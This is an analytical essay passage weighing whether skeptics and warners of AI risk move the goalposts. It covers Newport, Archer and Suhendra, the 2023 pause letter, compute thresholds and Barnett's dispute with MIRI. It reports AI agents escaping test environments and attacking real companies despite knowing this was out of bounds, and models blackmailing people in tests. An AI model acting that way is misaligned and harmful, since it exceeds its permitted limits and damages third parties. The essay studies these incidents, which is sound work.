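Cal Newport had offered an explanation for such incidents before the attack. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, published in the autumn of 2025, he responded to an interview in which Yudkowsky described an OpenAI model that had left its test environment during a hacking exercise. Newport said that a language model alone can only produce the next word, so it makes no sense to call it out of control. He attributed the unpredictable behavior to the agent, the program that someone has built around the model.

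Newport (2026) applied the same idea to a report of "scheming" chatbots in the spring. *AI Reality Check* traced most of the incidents to home-made agents without safeguards, and to the viral posts about them. In June, his *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* accused AI companies of solemnly describing the harm their products will do while acting helpless to prevent it.

Newport (2026) first responded to the attack in July, in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, by explaining the control program that gave OpenAI's models their hacking tools. He pointed out that a model can't break into anything without such a program. By September he was angrier. An Anthropic engineer had resigned with a warning about superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

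Newport replied in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* by blaming a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and a model without guardrails, face almost no restrictions on what they may do, and run for days without supervision. He had earlier compared building one to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He argued that ordinary coding agents are different, since millions of people use them and OpenAI found no severe incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records.

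Newport (2026) published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* a day later. He compared OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and argued that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can build superintelligence, because nobody knows how and scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He still wants outside intervention, and suggested that it might come from Congress.

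Newport is right that the company was reckless, but recklessness doesn't explain the agent's behavior. In his own comparison, an experimental car swerves at pedestrians. The company's carelessness explains why pedestrians were nearby, but not why the car swerved. Newport suggests a reason in passing when he says that companies train these models to suggest more aggressive actions. This is surprisingly close to Alexander's view that training for success produces agents that pursue it too hard. But Newport thinks companies could abandon this kind of agent and lose almost nothing, while Alexander thinks they are building it because they want AI that can do long tasks alone.

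Newport has not retreated from his earlier position. He blamed agents in 2025 and still does, and in both years he wrote that "we have no idea" how to build the more powerful machines. His concern about nearer harms has grown, as he acknowledges. But neither September post names an event that would change his mind about superintelligence. If a language model designed a clearly better successor with little human help, he would find that very hard to reconcile with his view, since he dismisses the prospect as an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists. His view of the incidents would be hard to defend if an ordinary coding agent, with its safeguards on and a person supervising it, broke into another company.

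### Archer and Suhendra on why the AIs are not going rogue

Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, published in the magazine Noema. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself because the machine would need enough general intelligence to overpower humanity, but not enough to notice when carrying out an order literally has become absurd.

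Archer and Suhendra argue that human intelligence is general partly because people can ask whether a plan still makes sense when it keeps running into obstacles. They say language models lack this ability, and call them "plot extenders" that continue a story from the inside and cannot recognize when the story itself is incoherent. On this view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the limits of their intelligence, because they could hack but could not question the purpose of the hacking.

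The argument is similar to Rodney Brooks's objection but more elaborate, and it has the same weakness that Russell found there: a machine can understand the trouble it causes without caring. METR's transcripts show something like that, since the agents noticed that the attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway.

One of Anthropic's cases poses another problem for skeptics. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked. Later it realized its mistake and stopped at once. That looks very much like abandoning a plan because of evidence against it. Anthropic found that the model usually carried on when researchers reran the episode, so the good behavior may have been luck, but even a lucky instance would show that such behavior is possible.

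Archer and Suhendra could reply that the model was only extending a different plot, in which the hero discovers the truth and stops. That reply would make it hard to imagine any behavior that counted against their view, and they name no event that would. The clearest candidate is an agent that reliably stops to question a bad instruction, understands the objection, and then decides to harm people anyway. Their essay appeared in October 2026, so it can't show what they would have said before July, though Brooks's version of the argument was in print by 2019.

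Their definition also makes the disagreement look bigger than it is, since they accept that these systems pose risks. An AI that breaks into a hospital because it can't see that its plan is absurd does the same harm whether or not it counts as truly general.

### Whether "human error" is a new goalpost

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argued most strongly that human error was to blame. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, and that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Etzioni also emphasized human failures. To people who had warned for years that AI would get around its limits, this sounded like moving the goalposts, because skeptics had said that AI wouldn't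 do such things and then, after it did, blamed people for letting it.

The charge of moving the goalposts fails against the skeptics with the clearest records, Narayanan and Newport. Neither had said that an AI breaking out would be a reason to change his mind, and both had already said the danger lay in what people build and fail to restrain. Alexander complains, without naming anyone, about people who dismiss a coming event as speculative until it happens. Anyone who said that language models would never pursue a goal this way should answer him.

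The argument over human error partly confuses why the agents were able to attack real companies with why they chose to. People configured the tests badly, which explains how the agents could attack but not why they did. Anthropic addresses both, saying that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that Claude should have behaved properly anyway. Casey Newton made a similar point in July in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, writing that companies can be responsible for their models without having them fully under control.

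Even a skeptic who accepts only the first answer has a reason to worry more, because the risk depends on how careless companies are as well as on AI. Blaming human error is reassuring only to people who expect humans to stop making errors. Suppose Hal thought in 2025 that there was a 5 percent chance that AI companies would neglect basic precautions, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if they did and 0.1 percent if they didn't. His estimate of the total risk was then about 0.6 percent. If the summer of 2026 persuades him that the chance of neglect is 50 percent, his estimate rises to about 5 percent, although he has learned nothing new about AI.

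The phrase moves the goalposts if it can explain every possible incident, since someone always built the system and can be blamed. Khlaaf's strong wording makes her claim testable, because it implies that a company that follows basic engineering practice will not have an incident like this one. If a company did follow it and still lost control of its agents, she would have to drop the claim or amend it. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) already expect such a case, and say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

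In *Some of All Fears*, the sports and technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) takes it for granted that AI will soon be improving itself, if it isn't already, and can imagine escaped agents roaming the internet and scamming people for money to keep running. He stays calm because he doubts that they will ever have malicious intentions, or that humans will be helpless if they do. He notes that biological weapons are difficult to make, nuclear launches need several people, and banks keep backups offline. Another breakout would therefore not contradict his view. He doesn't say what would, but an agent that got past one of those obstacles without human help would considerably weaken his argument.

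## Whether the same charge holds against those who warn of AI risk

Skeptics also accuse people who warn of AI risk of moving the goalposts. Those people have warned about one generation of models after another, and each time no catastrophe followed, they began warning about the next. Skeptics argue that if they must explain why AI passed tests they didn't expect it to pass, people who warn of catastrophe should explain why powerful models did no great harm.

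The four tests for moved goalposts also apply to people who warn of AI risk, but the accuser has to start from an event that someone said in advance would make them less worried.

### What the pause letter of 2023 predicted

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write safety rules that outside experts would enforce. More than 31,000 people signed. The labs did not pause, and by 2026 anyone could use much stronger models, none of which had caused a catastrophe.

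Whether this should embarrass the signers depends on what the letter predicted, and it predicted very little. It stated that AI able to compete with humans "can pose profound risks". Its most alarming passages are questions, which can't turn out to be false, such as whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, or risk losing control of our civilization. This was a good way to collect signatures from people who feared different things, but it left later readers almost nothing to check.

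The letter did state a rule, that people should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. This rule sets a threshold for caution, as a town does when it sets a speed limit of 20 miles per hour outside a school. The town is not predicting that the next car to do 25 will hit a child, so a driver who does 25 without hitting one has not proved the town wrong. But if cars did 40 there for years without an accident, the town should consider whether the limit was too low.

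The institute was fairly modest about its forecasts at the time. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it said it assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Asked what it expected in six months, it described what it hoped companies and governments would do, and said the reforms would take longer. When the six months ended, its press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), opened with political results such as a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in Congress.

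So the charge of moving the goalposts doesn't hold against the letter. The letter's condition for reassurance was justified confidence that the systems were safe. The release of stronger models did not meet that condition, because surviving a risk doesn't prove there was none. But the condition has the same defect as Newport's promise to worry once somebody convinces him, since only the people who set a condition like this can say when it has been met.

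In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Surveys could measure both, so this condition is easier to check. The new threshold is far above GPT-4, but raising it would count as moving the goalposts only if the institute had said in 2023 that anything stronger than GPT-4 would bring disaster. It had only asked for caution, so it is fairer to ask what it learned from the models in between.

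Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME that March, he wrote that the key issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans, and that "key thresholds there may not be obvious". MIRI's *The Problem* also concerns smarter-than-human AI. Neither warning implied that a model slightly better than GPT-4 would probably kill anyone.

### Warnings that come early on purpose

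Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* defends repeated warnings with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Anyone who warns of a danger before it is certain will usually be early, so we should expect a run of false alarms from a sensible doctor as well as a foolish one.

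Alexander doesn't think all warnings deserve this defense. Someone who says before every election that the winning party will abolish democracy should lose credibility after repeated safe elections, because the danger does not grow with each election as it does with each dose. He also thinks mild warnings should lose credibility slowly and extreme ones quickly.

Suppose that in 2023 Iris gave even odds to two theories, one that each new generation of AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other that it has no chance. After four harmless generations, she should still give the first theory a 45 percent chance. If that theory had instead put the danger at 50 percent per generation, she should now give it only about 6 percent. People who signed the pause letter because of a small risk therefore have little to take back, unlike anyone who told the public that the next model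 would probably bring disaster.

The comparison with a drug makes Alexander's case look easier to make than it is, because doctors know that every drug is poisonous at some dose. To support the same assumption about AI, he says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. Few skeptics would disagree. But LeCun and Pinker doubt that AI will turn on humanity at any level of ability, and no one has experience with AI comparable to a doctor's experience with other drugs. Alexander shows that early warnings can be reasonable, but he does not show that a capable enough AI would turn on humanity.

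### Models above the computing thresholds

Governments needed a way to decide which models to watch before they knew what those models could do. They chose training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

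Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, which Rohit Krishnan wrote after the release of GPT-5, calls 10²⁶ the "supposed threshold of danger" and observes that companies have passed it, even with models that anyone can download. Krishnan also notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released models above 10²⁵, many with little safety training, and that no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed.

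Krishnan's phrase misdescribes the thresholds' purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended them as a first filter that helps regulators decide which models to examine before anyone has run tests. They called the computing used in training a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for its danger, so they thought it generally should not determine by itself which safeguards a company needs. They also planned for the possibility that models above a threshold would turn out to pose little risk, and wrote that regulators should then raise it. They added that regulators should perhaps lower it as better methods get the same ability from less computing.

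Krishnan's criticism applies better to the European law, which presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". This is closer to a claim about danger, and years of harmless models are evidence that the threshold was too low. By Heim and Koessler's own rule, that is a reason to raise it. Anyone who told the public that AI becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ would have to explain why so little happened.

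The incidents of 2026 weaken Krishnan's argument, but they don't justify judging danger by the number of training operations. He could no longer say that powerful models had not broken into anything, and his quiet period now looks like the patient's experience at 250 milligrams. But the break-ins did no major harm, and they depended on hacking tools and badly configured tests, which that number doesn't measure.

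### Barnett and the machine that understands values

The best-documented accusation against people who fear AI is that they ignored good news. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI somewhat less worried. An AI might understand human values without revealing that understanding, state them openly and reliably enough for people to use its answers as a guide, or care about them.

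Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values and had always thought it would be hard to make AI care about them. His argument was about what MIRI had called the "value identification problem", which is to find a function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to doing this about as well as an ordinary person, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible reply. It also generally did what people meant, even when their words were ambiguous. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as humans.

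His evidence came from MIRI's own writings:

- In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and forgets to ask that she be unhurt. Yudkowsky's point was that a safe wish would have to include everything the person values.
- Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares described the broom in the film *Fantasia* that floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and said the important work included both finding the right objective and making the AI pursue it.
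- MIRI's technical agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because people would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared GPT-4's understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but are no reason to think it can.

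Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and said this had changed some of their ideas. But he argued that this progress could make alignment look easy only to someone who had thought poor language skills were a big part of the difficulty. If people at MIRI had believed that, he said, it should be easy to find one of them saying so.

It is fair to demand that of an accuser, and the technical agenda largely supports Bensinger. In a passage that Barnett quotes, which MIRI wrote before GPT-4 existed, the agenda says it is "not sufficient" to build a system smart enough to work out what people intended, because the system must also be built to pursue those goals. Barnett objected that he had never denied this, and that the replies were answering a claim he had explicitly rejected.

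Barnett is right that the older texts treat specifying values as a serious problem in itself. In an old essay, Bensinger considered instructing an early AI to become friendly once it was smart enough to know what friendliness is. He objected that programmers would have to write the instruction in code, and that nothing in the early machine would know what "friendliness" meant. GPT-4 is nowhere near superintelligent, but it already has a good idea of what the word means. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a related reason to doubt MIRI's argument: today's AI learns concepts such as honesty from human writing very early in its development.

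Commenters on Barnett's post disagreed about how useful this early understanding is. A program could ask GPT-4 what is good before it acts, but one commenter pointed out that it could also phone a random stranger, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Another answered that a stranger would be slow and lack the context, whereas a language model inside the system could follow every decision. This is a good answer, but the system would still have to act on the advice.

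A defender of MIRI's position argued that training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they make it fail at its tasks, but may not correct its goals, because an AI with the wrong goals may do those tasks just as well. A critic called 1a3orn replied that the trainers decide what to reward, and can penalize bad conduct as heavily as mistakes in chemistry. The defender answered that an AI might then behave well only because it had worked out what its trainers wanted.

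The attack on Hugging Face gave MIRI's side some support, since the agents knew the attack was unethical and, at least in that situation, did not care enough. They also behaved more like Mickey's broom than Barnett had expected of AI in the near future. But in most ordinary use, language models still do roughly what people mean, which was the larger part of his point.

Yudkowsky also said it was very bad news that AI had come through deep learning, because nobody can see how such systems reach their answers. He thought it slightly good news that language models might be at the center of advanced AI, because human sentences could then play a part in its thinking. Barnett may reasonably think Yudkowsky gave the good news too little weight. But Yudkowsky never said he would relax once AI understood people, and he gave reasons for staying worried, so he did not move the goalposts.

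### How closely the two defenses match

Pinker and MIRI have nearly the same defense. Pinker can say that his calm never depended on language models making blunders, and Yudkowsky and Bensinger can say that their fear never depended on AI misunderstanding people. Pinker's 2022 letter and MIRI's technical agenda support these claims. Pinker's record is a little clearer, because he discussed in advance what it would mean if the blunders stopped. Yudkowsky regretted that MIRI had no such statement about something like GPT-4, which he said nobody had predicted.

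Events have also damaged an argument on each side. In 2015, Pinker argued that since progress was slow, engineers would have time to design safeguards. Bensinger argued that since early AI would be ignorant, programmers couldn't simply tell it to become good. Neither man's conclusion depended on that argument alone. A reader who excuses one of them because of what he wrote earlier should excuse the other, and should expect both to say what has replaced the damaged argument.

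Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later made a broader accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that Yudkowsky and Soares fit every new result to their theory after the fact. Barnett and his coauthors founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. The coauthors complain that Yudkowsky and Soares say companies trained friendly chatbots to seem that way, but count it as evidence of alien drives when a chatbot blackmails someone in a test or calls itself MechaHitler. Barnett and his coauthors find these misdeeds all too human. They compare distrust of friendly AI to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies of trying to poison the office.

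A job candidate in an interview is a closer comparison than the coworker, because the candidate has practiced and wants to pass. An insult from the candidate is strong evidence of bad character, but politeness is only weak evidence of good character. Suppose an AI with dangerous goals would misbehave in 5 percent of tests and a safe one in 1 percent. A single bad result would multiply the odds of danger by five, while a good result would lower them by only about 4 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore react much more to bad behavior than to good. But 50 good results, if each were independent evidence, would lower the odds by about 87 percent, so Barnett and colleagues are right about Yudkowsky and Soares if the two say that good behavior counts for nothing.

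### Which differences matter

People who warn of AI risk often say that their position is fundamentally different from the skeptics'. Good behavior by weak AI can't refute a warning about superintelligence, and only a catastrophe, which might leave no survivors, could completely refute a risk skeptic. Both positions can therefore last for decades without being decisively refuted, and lasting that long shouldn't count in favor of either.

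This difference does affect who can move a goalpost, because people can never fail the test if no event before the end could meet their condition. Both sides can fix this by naming something observable that would come earlier. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did so when they said their median estimate would rise tenfold if AI were found to be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

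Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book, as in the dragon comparison, that people have to be right about a powerful AI the first time, which makes such early tests harder to find. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and people would learn which safeguards fail from AI systems with that much power. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to be able to say what those systems will do. Even if a sudden jump in power is coming, a theory about how training shapes goals should predict something about the AI systems that come before it.

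The dispute over the burden of proof is different, because it concerns what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. The pause letter put the burden on developers. Krishnan objects to demanding proof of safety before anyone has built the technology, and argues that engineers make things safe as they build them, since nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often. That argument works best when the buyer is the one who gets hurt, but Hugging Face was not a customer choosing whether to accept the risk of OpenAI's test. Whichever rule is wiser, preferring one doesn't show that someone abandoned a condition they had set. The burden of proof matters to the charge only if someone switched rules after the evidence turned against them, for example by asking critics to prove danger in 2023 and then, after an incident, asking them to prove that nothing else could have caused it.

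The harm from being wrong also differs, which again matters for policy. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than a long delay, and the delay would certainly prevent it, then the delay is worth it whenever the risk is above 0.1 percent. Someone can therefore support a pause while expecting AI to turn out well. But caution can be the more harmful mistake. Krishnan recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann was so sure the Soviet Union would use nuclear weapons that he recommended bombing Moscow first.

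High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, but they don't make the probability larger. If someone said in 2023 that the next generation of AI would probably cause a disaster, and now answers questions about that forecast by saying that extinction would be very bad, they have given a reason for precautions but haven't explained the forecast.
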